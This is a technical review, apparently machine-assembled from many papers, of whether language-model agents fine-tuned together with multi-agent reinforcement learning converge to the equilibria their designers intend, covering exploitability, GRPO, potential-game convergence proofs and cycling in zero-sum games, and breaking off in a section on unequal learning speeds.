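# Whether independently fine-tuned language model agents converge to the equilibria designers intend

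## What would it mean for trained agents to reach the intended equilibrium?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs that act in the same task and learn by trial and error, each from a numerical reward. Early research used simple games and small neural networks. More recently, researchers have used it to fine-tune large language models (train them further from an existing starting point) to work in teams where, for example, one model plans and another writes code. Nearly all of this work dates from the eighteen months before May 2026, according to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. One standard for judging the outcome is the equilibrium, a concept from game theory, and the people who design these teams usually have a particular equilibrium in mind.

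Suppose a planner model reads a mathematics problem and writes a plan, and a solver model reads the problem and the plan and writes an answer. A program checks the answer against the known one and gives both models a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each model is an agent because it acts in a shared task and receives a reward. Its weights and prompt together define its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each text it could write in each situation.

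The set-up is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. For the planner and solver, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action is a plan or an answer. Uᵢ(π) is the total reward that agent i can expect when all agents follow the policies π. The planner's best response to a fixed solver policy is the policy that gives the planner the highest expected total reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, also define an approximate version, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more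 than ε by such a change.

By a classical theorem, an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many agents, states and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But the theorem assumes that agents can use any possible policy, and a given neural network can express only some of them. It also doesn't establish whether any training process reaches an equilibrium.

### Four separate questions

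Asking whether training "worked" for the planner and the solver combines four questions: whether training settles, whether it settles at an equilibrium of the rewards used in training, whether that equilibrium is the one the designer wanted, and whether the rewards express what the designer wanted. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that the field pursued several distinct aims without naming them, which made results hard to compare. Results for language models can easily become hard to compare for the same reason, because a yes to one of the four questions implies little about the next.

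Settling can fail when everything else is in order. Suppose the planner can write plans either as numbered steps or as code, the solver can read either format, and the pair succeeds only if the two match. Start them mismatched and let each jump to whatever would have suited its partner's last move. Both switch, they mismatch again, and the loop never ends, although two perfectly good equilibria are available. (Smaller steps and a little randomness would usually break it.)

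Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, trained an Engineer model to write a "harness", a program that tracks the state of a task and guides a second model, the Solver, through it. In a baseline run, they updated the two models in long alternating phases. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find the cause, they tested two successive versions of the Solver with the same saved harness. The later version's success rate was 47.5 points lower. Without any harness it was still 34.5 points lower, so the Solver itself had got worse. The other 13.0 points came from a worsening fit between the Solver and the harness. In one task, cleaning a sponge and putting it on a cart, the later Solver finished in 14 turns by itself but hit the 50-turn limit with the old harness. The run shows that the pair failed to keep a good joint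 policy, but five checkpoints from one run are too few to tell whether the models were cycling or settling into a worse joint policy.

A pair of agents can also stop changing at a point that is not an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model produces during training. If the solver never checks its arithmetic in any sampled answer, no update can strengthen checking, and the weights may stop changing even though a better policy is close by. The reward curve then looks as flat as it would at an equilibrium.

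The agents could also reach the wrong equilibrium. Suppose the solver gets 60% of problems right when it ignores the plan, 80% when it follows a real plan, and 50% when it follows empty boilerplate. The designer wants the equilibrium in which the planner writes real plans and the solver follows them. But it is also an equilibrium for the planner to write boilerplate and the solver to ignore it. A better plan wouldn't increase the planner's reward, since the solver doesn't use plans, and following boilerplate would lower the solver's accuracy by ten percentage points. Training could settle there permanently, with the planner contributing nothing.

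Finally, even if the pair reaches the designer's intended division of labour at an equilibrium, the reward may have measured the wrong thing. The checking program sees only the final number, so bad reasoning that produces the right number earns full marks. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to write a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. Their reward scored the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the number of transition words, which stood in for coherence. The trained pair reached a normalised return of 94.5%, against 36.7% for a single untrained model of about their combined size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics are simple approximations. The pair learned to earn the reward, but showing that the summaries improved would take other evidence.

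### Measuring the distance from an equilibrium

Exploitability puts a number on the second question. For each agent, take the reward it would earn by switching to a best response, subtract the reward it earns now, and add up the differences:

Exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ]

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except agent i. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only when every agent is already playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. (Some papers divide by the number of agents.) In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the same quantity goes by the name of duality gap.

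Liu and colleagues give a payoff table that makes a good exercise. We will call its two actions "contribute" and "hold back". The first number in each cell is the planner's reward and the second is the solver's.

| | Solver contributes | Solver holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner contributes** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Planner holds back** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both contribute, each could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by holding back, so exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2. If only the planner contributes, it earns 1 and would drop to 0 by holding back, while the solver earns 6 and would drop to 5 by contributing. Neither can gain by switching, so exploitability is 0. If each contributes nine times in ten, each earns 4.68 on average and could earn 5.4 by always holding back, so exploitability is 2 × 0.72 = 1.44.

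The outcome with the best total, 10, therefore has exploitability 2, while the two lopsided equilibria each total only 7. A third equilibrium, in which each agent picks with equal odds, totals 6. A designer who wants the 10 and monitors exploitability would see it fall to zero as the outcome got worse. This problem is caused entirely by how the reward divides the total. Liu and colleagues also show a split that keeps the total in every cell the same but makes mutual contribution the equilibrium. Under that split, each agent gets 5 when both contribute, and when only one does, the one that holds back gets 4 and the other gets 3.

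Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula for language models, because it ranges over every policy. A researcher can instead freeze one agent, train the other further against it, and measure the gain. The measured gain is a lower bound, because the extra training may miss a better response.

Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well against particular opponents. Shoham and colleagues point to rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is to choose at random with equal odds. That policy never loses on average, but it never wins a tournament, because winners predict their opponents' moves. Shoham and colleagues do expect two computer programs that play each other for long enough to drift towards the equilibrium. Their warning concerns games with very large strategy spaces, which include conversation in natural language.

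### What has to converge

"Training converges" can mean several things, and the differences matter once somebody has to deploy a model. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence …*, define three of them for zero-sum games by looking at the duality gap of the policies at each step t up to a final step T:

- Last-iterate convergence: the gap of the policies at step T goes to zero.
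- Random-iterate convergence: the average of the gaps over steps 1 to T goes to zero, so a step picked at random is probably close to equilibrium.
- Best-iterate convergence: the smallest gap over steps 1 to T goes to zero, so at least one good step turns up along the way.

Each implies the next, but not the reverse. Cai and colleagues proved a guarantee on how fast the best iterate converges under optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, that holds across a whole class of two-by-two games. Earlier work had shown that no such guarantee is possible for the last iterate in these games.

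Most classical theorems instead establish convergence of the time average, meaning that each player's policies, averaged over all of training, approach an equilibrium. For example, if two rock-paper-scissors players cycle through the three moves forever, each player's average approaches one third on each move, which is the equilibrium and has zero exploitability. At every step, though, both play a pure action, and exploitability is 2 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The time average therefore converges even though none of the three iterate notions holds. When agents' rewards partly conflict, the average of joint play may satisfy only a weaker condition, coarse correlated equilibrium, under which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed policy.

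For a planner and a solver, the last iterate is the natural focus because developers normally ship the final weights. Averaging the weights of many checkpoints does not produce a model with the average behaviour. To deploy the true time average, a developer would have to keep old checkpoints and draw one at random for each game. Storage wouldn't prevent this. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) store past versions as small add-on sets of weights, though they use them as training opponents.

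A fourth practice, common in training reports, resembles reporting the best iterate. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, report each team's accuracy at its "selected peak", the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy in the first 300 steps, and track the decline after the peak separately. This is sensible engineering, but it selects on reward, and the payoff table shows that the point with the highest reward need not be near any equilibrium. If it isn't, further training could move the agents away from it.

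### How GRPO changes a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. A policy-gradient method samples an answer, obtains its reward, and adjusts the weights to make that answer likelier if the reward beat expectations and less likely if it fell short. The direction of the adjustment is the average of

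A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where ∇ log π is the direction in the space of weights that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest, and A is the advantage, the reward minus some estimate of what was to be expected. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, a critic, to supply that estimate.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples N answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ:

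Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

Suppose the solver writes eight answers to one problem and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and *SmartThinker* (2026) describes the method the same way. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no gradient. This is how a pair of agents comes to rest away from equilibrium, since a better answer exists but none of the samples contain it.

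The full GRPO objective, introduced by Shao and colleagues in 2024 and restated in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), has two further parts. Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far in one update. A penalty, with weight β, grows as the trained policy diverges from a reference policy, usually the starting model. An agent trained with this penalty maximises reward minus penalty, so a resting point is at best an equilibrium for that combined objective. Wu and colleagues give both agents the same task reward but a separate penalty each, so the agents' objectives are not quite identical. Zeng and colleagues train without an explicit penalty, and Liu and colleagues set its weight to zero.

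With two agents, the simplest approach is to run this procedure twice. Piche and colleagues write it as one policy-gradient update per agent, each with its own advantage. (The solver's eight answers may now follow eight different plans, which disrupts the comparison within the group.) Training the agents this way is called independent learning, because each agent updates its own policy from its own experience and reward and treats the other as part of the environment. That environment now contains a learner, so it is no longer stable, a problem usually called nonstationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states that single-agent methods suffice if the other agents don't learn, but that learning by the others breaks the assumption behind those methods' guarantees.

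An independent learner also ignores how its actions affect what its partner learns. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the row player earns one point more from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. However, a column player that adapts will learn to answer a steady Down with Left, which gives the row player 2, and a steady Up with Right, which gives the row player 3. An update that compares actions against the partner's current behavior leads the row player to Down, and so to the lower payoff.

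### Who trains with whom

Papers on "multi-agent" training describe quite different arrangements, and the theory of independent learners covers only some of them.

In the arrangement closest to the theory, each agent has its own weights and its own reward. A common variant keeps the weights separate but shares the reward. Wu and colleagues use it for their Engineer and Solver, Liu and colleagues for their pairs, and Zeng and colleagues in the runs where each role has its own adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen base model. A shared reward depends only on the team's result, so in Zeng and colleagues' voting teams, a model that answered wrongly still gets the full reward if the team's final answer is right. When the researchers scored each voter on its own answer instead, the voters still ended up weaker than a model trained alone, so the shared reward explains only part of that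 gap.

In the single-turn case, the method that Liu and colleagues call centralised differs little from independent learning. Each agent's update uses the common reward, the group's mean reward and the probability of the agent's own text, all of which an independent learner with a shared reward would have. Their concern that independent methods lack convergence guarantees therefore applies to their own method too.

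A central critic departs further from independent training. During training, it uses all the agents' observations and actions to predict the return. After training, each agent acts on its own information. Wu and colleagues use an intermediate design in which each agent has its own critic, which receives a short summary of the conditions under which the two agents are working together, including the training version.

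Another option is to freeze the partner, which Zhang calls the cheapest and most common way to train a model that directs others. This turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. Its solution is a best response to the frozen partner, but the partner's policy need not be a best response in return. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) describes training a planning agent to help answer questions about tables, then a coding agent that works from the trained planner's plans, and then an answering agent on top of both. The planner learned with untrained partners, so it may not be a best response to the trained ones that replaced them. Freezing can also lower performance. When Wu and colleagues trained only the Solver, with fresh harnesses from a frozen Engineer, success reached 90.5%, against 97.0% for their full method, which trains both.

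The last arrangement uses one set of weights for every role and tells the roles apart by prompt. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework, lets users choose full sharing, partial sharing or full separation of models across roles. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a single shared policy a predominant approach in multi-agent systems built on language models. The training studies it lists include one where a coder and a tester share a policy and one where a single model plays zero-sum games against itself. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the main experiments use one model as both searcher and answer-writer to save computation.

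Agents that share weights do not learn independently in the strict sense. As Zhao and colleagues explain, separate policies are each updated on their own agent's data, whereas a shared policy is updated on all the agents' data in a single batch. Training on the planner's episodes therefore also changes the solver. Neither role can change its policy alone, yet Nash equilibrium is defined in terms of such unilateral changes. Training can also settle at weights where the two roles' gradients cancel, even though neither role is playing its best response.

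With the payoff table above, for example, where training settles depends on whether the two sides share a policy. In the shared case, one policy plays both sides with no cue as to which side it is on, contributes with probability p, and is rewarded on each side with that side's own payoff. Contributing earns 5p + (1 − p) and holding back earns 6p, so the update is proportional to 1 − 2p, and p moves to one half from either direction. The expected total there is 6. If two separate policies start near one half, any small gap between them grows until one contributes and the other holds back, for a total of 7. A role prompt lets a single network act differently on each side, so training in practice falls somewhere between these two cases.

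In the few direct comparisons, sharing weights changed what the agents learned. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals*, the shared model was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters for the two roles then overtook it by a widening margin. Zeng and colleagues found that separate adapters learned faster and usually peaked higher. They traced much of the difference to how the shared update averages over tokens, which gave roles with short outputs disproportionate influence on the shared weights. When they reweighted the roles, the shared policy learned as fast and peaked as high as the separate policies, then declined as the separate policies had.

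## Do agents that share a reward converge?

A shared reward is the most favourable case for independent learners, and theorists understand it fairly well. If agents share a reward and each follows its own policy gradient in small enough steps, their joint policy approaches a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, though possibly a poor one. The proofs also cover potential games, a wider class in which agents' rewards may differ but a single function tracks how much each agent would gain by changing only its own policy.

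### Potential games

In a one-step game, let uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be agent i's reward when it plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ. The game is a potential game if a single function Φ satisfies

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent and every choice of actions. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts, Monderer and Shapley introduced the class in 1996 and proved it equivalent to congestion games, in which agents share facilities whose cost depends on how many use them.

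When all agents have the same reward function r, setting Φ = r satisfies the equation. Games with different rewards can satisfy it too. In the contribute-or-hold-back table, Φ can be 1 in the two cells where exactly one agent contributes and 0 in the other two. If the partner contributes, holding back raises an agent's reward from 5 to 6 and Φ from 0 to 1. If the partner holds back, holding back as well lowers the reward from 1 to 0 and Φ from 1 to 0. Agents that raise Φ therefore move away from mutual contribution, the outcome with the best total. With a fully shared reward, Φ is the team's own reward, so raising it never makes the team worse off.

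Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the definition to games with many steps. They replace the one-step reward with the value Vᵢ(s, π), the total discounted reward that agent i can expect from state s under the joint policy π. A Markov potential game is one where some Φ satisfies

Vᵢ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

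for every agent, state and set of policies. Equivalently, each agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. If the agents receive the same reward at every step, they all have the same value function, and that function is a potential. A planner and a solver that both earn 1 for a right answer therefore play a Markov potential game, however many messages they exchange.

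### Why checking each state isn't enough

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game, and that a Markov potential game can have states that are not potential games. In one of their examples of the first case, agent A earns 2 per step in state 0 while B earns nothing, and in state 1 the payments are reversed. The agents' actions don't affect the immediate reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the actions determine the next state, which flips if one agent picks 0 and the other picks 1. In state 0, A does better if the picks match and B does better if they don't, as in the zero-sum game of matching pennies. Whatever the fixed picks, one agent would do better by switching, so no equilibrium in deterministic policies exists. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game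 is not a Markov potential game.

A milder failure occurs when the agents' interests broadly agree but their actions determine how long they stay in a state. Each agent's policy then changes how often the other collects its private part of the reward, and no exact potential exists. Leonardos and colleagues' example still has an ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever an agent gains, but not by the same amount. Policy gradient still converges in such games if the function is differentiable, but the rate is unknown.

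Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a purely competitive state. Suppose two agents play a zero-sum game and, one step later, each receives what the other just won, scaled up to offset the discount. Both then earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

A game is a Markov potential game if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. Language model agents don't meet this condition, because their text becomes part of the next state. Identical rewards are sufficient by themselves, and they are the main case in practice. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) points to a lack of other real-world games that anyone can prove to be Markov potential games.

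### Two agents that have to match

Take again the planner and solver that must match formats, and let both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the planner picks numbered steps and q the probability that the solver does. The expected reward, which is also the potential, is

Φ(p, q) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

From p = 1 and q = 0, agents that both jump to a best response keep swapping places and earning 0. Gradient steps behave differently. The slope of Φ is 2q − 1 in p and 2p − 1 in q, so with step size η the updates are

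p ← p + η(2q − 1)  and  q ← q + η(2p − 1)

with both values clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting one update from the other shows that the disagreement p − q shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η at each step. Adding them shows that p + q − 1, the pair's joint lean towards numbered steps, grows by a factor of 1 + 2η until a probability reaches its limit.

For example, with η = 0.1 and starting probabilities p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the expected reward is initially 0.26. After five steps the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.51, and the reward is 0.50. After ten they are 0.85 and 0.77, and the reward is 0.69. At step thirteen both reach 1 and the agents always match. With η = 2 and the same start, the first update overshoots to p = 0 and q = 1. Both agents then switch actions at every step and never match, as best responders do.

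With small steps, the agents do badly if p + q starts at exactly 1. The pair then has no overall lean towards either action for learning to amplify, so it drifts to p = q = ½. This is a Nash equilibrium with a reward of only ½, but almost any noise will push the agents off it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021) proves a general version of this result for Markov potential games. Equilibria in which every action keeps a positive probability are saddle points of the potential, while strict equilibria, where any agent would lose by changing its policy alone, are local maxima.

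### The convergence proof

Leonardos and colleagues proved that small simultaneous steps reach an approximate equilibrium in every Markov potential game. The argument runs as follows.

1. The agents' separate gradients are blocks of one gradient. Agent i's value is Φ plus a term that agent i can't influence, so the gradient of its value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. When all the agents update at once, their steps together make up a single gradient-ascent step on Φ. No agent needs to know Φ.
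2. Small steps raise Φ. Its gradient changes at a limited rate, at most L = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³, where n is the number of agents, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and γ the discount factor. With a step size of 1/L, each update raises Φ by at least a constant times the squared distance that the policies move. Since Φ is bounded, the policies can't go on making large moves, and at least one of the first T moves must be of order 1/√T or smaller.
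3. A small move means that the policies are near a stationary point of Φ, where no small change in any agent's policy would raise Φ by much.
4. Near a stationary point, no agent can gain much by a large change either. With the other agents frozen, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Earlier work on such problems established a property called gradient domination: the gain from switching to the best policy is at most a constant times the gain that the gradient predicts. If the predicted gain is close to zero for every agent, the joint policy is close to a Nash equilibrium.

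At least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, for T of order 1/ε². In the matching game L is 2, so any step size up to ½ is safe. This limit on step size applies when agents update simultaneously. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that, for a large family of learning rules, the potential never falls if agents take turns, whatever the learning rate. In the matching game, one agent changes its policy while the other waits, so they match.

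The theorem guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one, because of the fourth step. For a single agent, gradient domination compares the current policy with the best possible policy, so a stationary point is a global optimum. With several agents, as Zhang, Ren and Li explain, the comparison holds only while the others' policies stay fixed. It doesn't cover improvements that require two agents to change together. A planner that writes boilerplate and a solver that ignores it therefore count as having converged under the theorem.

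The proof also relies on some strong assumptions:

- Policies are tabular, meaning that each action in each state has its own adjustable probability. An agent can then change its behaviour in one state without affecting any other, which is not true of a neural network's weights.
- The agents know their gradients exactly or have unbiased estimates of them. Zhang, Ren and Li remark that unbiasedness is difficult to secure in general.
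- Every state comes up often enough. The constant in the fourth step includes a "distribution mismatch coefficient", which compares how often a policy can visit a state with how often episodes start there. It becomes infinite if the agents can reach a state where no episode starts.
- Steps are small.

When the agents estimate gradients from samples, the number of updates needed rises from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁶, and each agent must also act at random a small fraction of the time. For ε = 0.1, that is an increase from a hundred to a million, before multiplying by large constants.

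The theoretical step size seems much smaller than necessary, at least in small games. Leonardos and colleagues ran an experiment with eight agents, four facilities and two states, in which overcrowding sends everyone to a worse state. The theorem requires a step size of about 0.00000001. They used 0.0001, and all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium. At 0.001, training no longer converged consistently.

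### Rates and assumptions in later work

Zhang, Ren and Li obtained the 1/ε² result at about the same time. Their method for learning from samples is different. Each agent estimates a model of the environment it faces while its partners keep their current policies, and computes its gradient from that model. The number of samples needed grows only linearly with the number of agents, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

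In ordinary policy gradient, the update for a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it, so behaviour in rare states improves slowly. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed that factor and obtained a bound that doesn't depend explicitly on the number of states. This let them extend the result beyond tabular problems to ones where an action's expected return, averaged over the partners' behaviour, is a linear function of known features. Such functions are still much simpler than a transformer. For fully shared rewards, they proved a better bound, which grows linearly with a mismatch coefficient instead of with its fourth power.

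These results guarantee either a good policy at some point during training or a small average gap, where the gap is the most any one agent could gain by deviating. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves the stronger property of last-iterate convergence. Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then renormalises. In a routing game with four agents, it converged in about 50 iterations, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary policy gradient. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it requires every action to start with a positive probability, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

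It also requires the resting points to be isolated from one another, which they aren't in the planner–solver game. If the planner writes a real plan with probability p, the solver gets an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.3p by following the plan and 0.6 by ignoring it, so following is better only when p is above one third. While the solver ignores the plan, p has no effect on accuracy, and the planner has no reason to change it. Every p from zero to one third is therefore an equilibrium, and these equilibria form a continuous line.

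In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) improved the rate to order 1/ε, which matches the single-agent case. They assume that agents can evaluate their policies exactly, that stationary points are isolated, and that each agent's best action stays better than its second-best by a positive margin in the limit. The bound grows as this "suboptimality gap" shrinks. In the matching run above, q was 0.51 after five steps, so the planner's two options differed in expected reward by only 0.02. The bound also grows as the probability an agent gives to its currently best action falls, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this probability can be arbitrarily small.

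*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) requires the least information. Agents learn online and never reset the environment. At each step, an agent sees only its own realised cost and updates its policy only for the current state. The average gap shrinks as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Some error terms don't shrink at all, including one that reflects how strongly a single agent's action affects the next state. But the bound has no mismatch coefficient.

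| Result | Main assumptions | Cost of reaching gap ε | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients, tabular policies | 1/ε² updates | Best iterate |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Unbiased sampled gradients, random exploration | 1/ε⁶ updates | Best iterate, in expectation |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | Every state visited; local models learned from samples | 1/ε⁶ samples | Best iterate |
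| Ding and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² updates | Average gap |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled returns, linear features | 1/ε⁵ samples | Average gap, in expectation |
| Fox and colleagues | Exact advantages, isolated resting points | No rate | Last iterate |
| Sun and colleagues | As for Fox and colleagues, plus a positive suboptimality gap | 1/ε updates, after an unknown threshold | Average gap |
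| Etesami | One sampled cost per step, no resets | About 1/ε^7.5 steps, down to a fixed error | Average gap, with high probability |

All of these results assume that every agent sees the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) relaxes this assumption. According to Etesami's review, its agents act on a window of recent history and still find approximate equilibria without communicating, as long as each agent's dynamics are decoupled from the others'. A planner and solver don't meet that condition.

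The constants in these rates can also be very large. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that follow-the-regularised-leader, a family that includes multiplicative weights, can need exponentially many iterations in the number of actions to approach an equilibrium, even in a two-player potential game. Natural policy gradient is the same rule as multiplicative weights in a game with one state. This slow convergence is compatible with the 1/ε rate because Sun and colleagues divide by quantities that can be exponentially small. Ordinary gradient ascent avoids the exponential slowdown at moderate precision.

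Identical rewards don't guarantee fast convergence either. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) studies fictitious play, in which each agent best-responds to its partner's average past behaviour. The paper constructs a game with two agents, identical payoffs and a single equilibrium, which fictitious play takes exponential time to reach.

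### Rewards that are almost shared

Teams often add private terms to a shared reward, such as a penalty on the length of each agent's own text. The game then usually has no exact potential, because the planner's choices affect how much the solver writes and therefore the solver's penalty. Guo and colleagues relax the definition so that when one agent changes its policy, the change in its expected return can differ from the change in the potential by up to α. They proved that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is an "α-potential game" for some α, so the label is informative only when α is small. A joint policy that maximises the approximate potential is an α-Nash equilibrium.

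Guo and colleagues proved that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)² for a team whose private terms never exceed κ per step. Suppose that the shared reward is at most 1 per step, the length charge is at most 0.05, and γ is 0.9. The bound on α is then 10, which is also the largest possible total shared reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a charge of at most 0.001, it falls to 0.2. The bound is probably pessimistic, because the α they computed numerically in a three-agent example grew much more slowly with γ.

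A positive α limits what further training can achieve. Guo and colleagues guarantee only that gradient ascent will bring the average gap down to a floor that grows with the square root of α and with the number of agents. Etesami obtains a less severe limit when the potential is the value of some step-by-step reward. A team reward with small private terms meets this condition if the shared part serves as the potential, and α is then added to the final gap.

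In *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, Plank and Zhang (2026) obtained a stronger result for a continuous-time game with quadratic costs. Each player steers its own state, and its cost depends on everyone's. If every pair of players affects each other symmetrically, independent policy gradient converges geometrically to the equilibrium that minimises the potential, which in their setting is a cost. Otherwise, it converges to an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to the asymmetry. They can identify which equilibrium the players reach because they assume the potential is convex, which rules out inferior local minima. The matching game has no comparable guarantee because it has two separate peaks.

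## Do agents with opposed rewards converge?

Agents with opposed rewards generally don't converge if each simply follows its own gradient. In a zero-sum game, a step that helps one agent hurts the other, so there is usually no single function that both agents' updates increase. Their policies can circle an equilibrium or move away from it, although the average of their policies over training still approaches it. Several changes to the learning rule make the policies themselves converge. The most widely used one pulls each policy towards a reference policy, which can also shift the point they converge to.

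### Why the policies spiral outwards

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability one half. Let player 1 show heads with probability ½ + x and player 2 with probability ½ + y. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4xy, and player 2's is −4xy. The slopes are 4y for player 1 and −4x for player 2, so simultaneous gradient steps of size η give

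x ← x + 4ηy  and  y ← y − 4ηx

Squaring the two new values and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step, whatever the step size. If the two agents shared a reward, the second update would have a plus sign instead of a minus, and the pair would almost always move to a corner where their choices match, as the planner and solver did.

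With η = 0.05, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. Players that start 0.1 from equilibrium reach the edge of the square, where one of them plays a pure action, in about a hundred steps or fewer. They then keep circling near the edge. Exploitability in this game is 2(|x| + |y|), so it is at most 0.28 at the start and stays between 1 and about 1.5 once the players are circling near the edge. A smaller η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, because each full turn multiplies the distance by about e^(4πη), an increase of 87% for η = 0.05 and 6% for η = 0.005.

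With infinitely small steps, the path is a closed circle. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time, in games with many moves and hidden information, such as poker. If the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

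### Why the average still approaches equilibrium

A player's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best fixed policy, given what its opponent actually did. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. After T rounds, the players have average regrets r₁ and r₂ and average policies x̄ and ȳ, and u denotes player 1's payoff.

1. Player 1's average payoff is at least max over x of u(x, ȳ), minus r₁. This uses the fact that u is linear in the opponent's policy, so playing x against each past policy in turn earns the same on average as playing x against ȳ.
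2. Player 2's average payoff is at least max over y of −u(x̄, y), minus r₂.
3. The two average payoffs sum to zero. Adding the inequalities gives max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ r₁ + r₂.

The left-hand side is the duality gap of the average policies, so it goes to zero along with the regrets. Gradient steps are no-regret if the step size shrinks suitably over training. The gap of the average policies then falls like 1/√T (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*), but the current policies may not converge.

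The argument depends on linearity, which fails in a game with many steps if one averages the action probabilities in each state. An agent's total reward is not a linear function of those probabilities, because its early choices determine how often its later ones matter. Developers who want to deploy the last network therefore need a different learning rule, even in theory.

### Unequal learning speeds

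One remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect improves its own worst case.

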